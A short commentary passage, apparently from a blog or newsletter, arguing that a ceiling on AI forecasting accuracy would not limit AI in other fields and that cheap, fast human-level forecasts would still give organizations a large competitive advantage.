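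Even if AI can't become much better than people at forecasting, it might at other skills. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* doubts that AI can keep improving at its recent rate, but also thinks that Alexander would concede too much to Narayanan and Kapoor if they were right about forecasting. Elections are hard to predict because they depend partly on chance. Finding a software flaw, a mathematical proof or a better battery design doesn't, since it exists whether or not anyone has found it. The irreducible error in forecasting therefore gives no reason to think that people are near the limit in those fields.

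A ceiling exactly at the human level would not make AI harmless either. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that an AI system produced in five minutes after consulting 212 sources, whereas hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An organization that could get expert judgment that cheaply and quickly on every decision would have a large advantage over its rivals, even if it were no wiser than the best of them.
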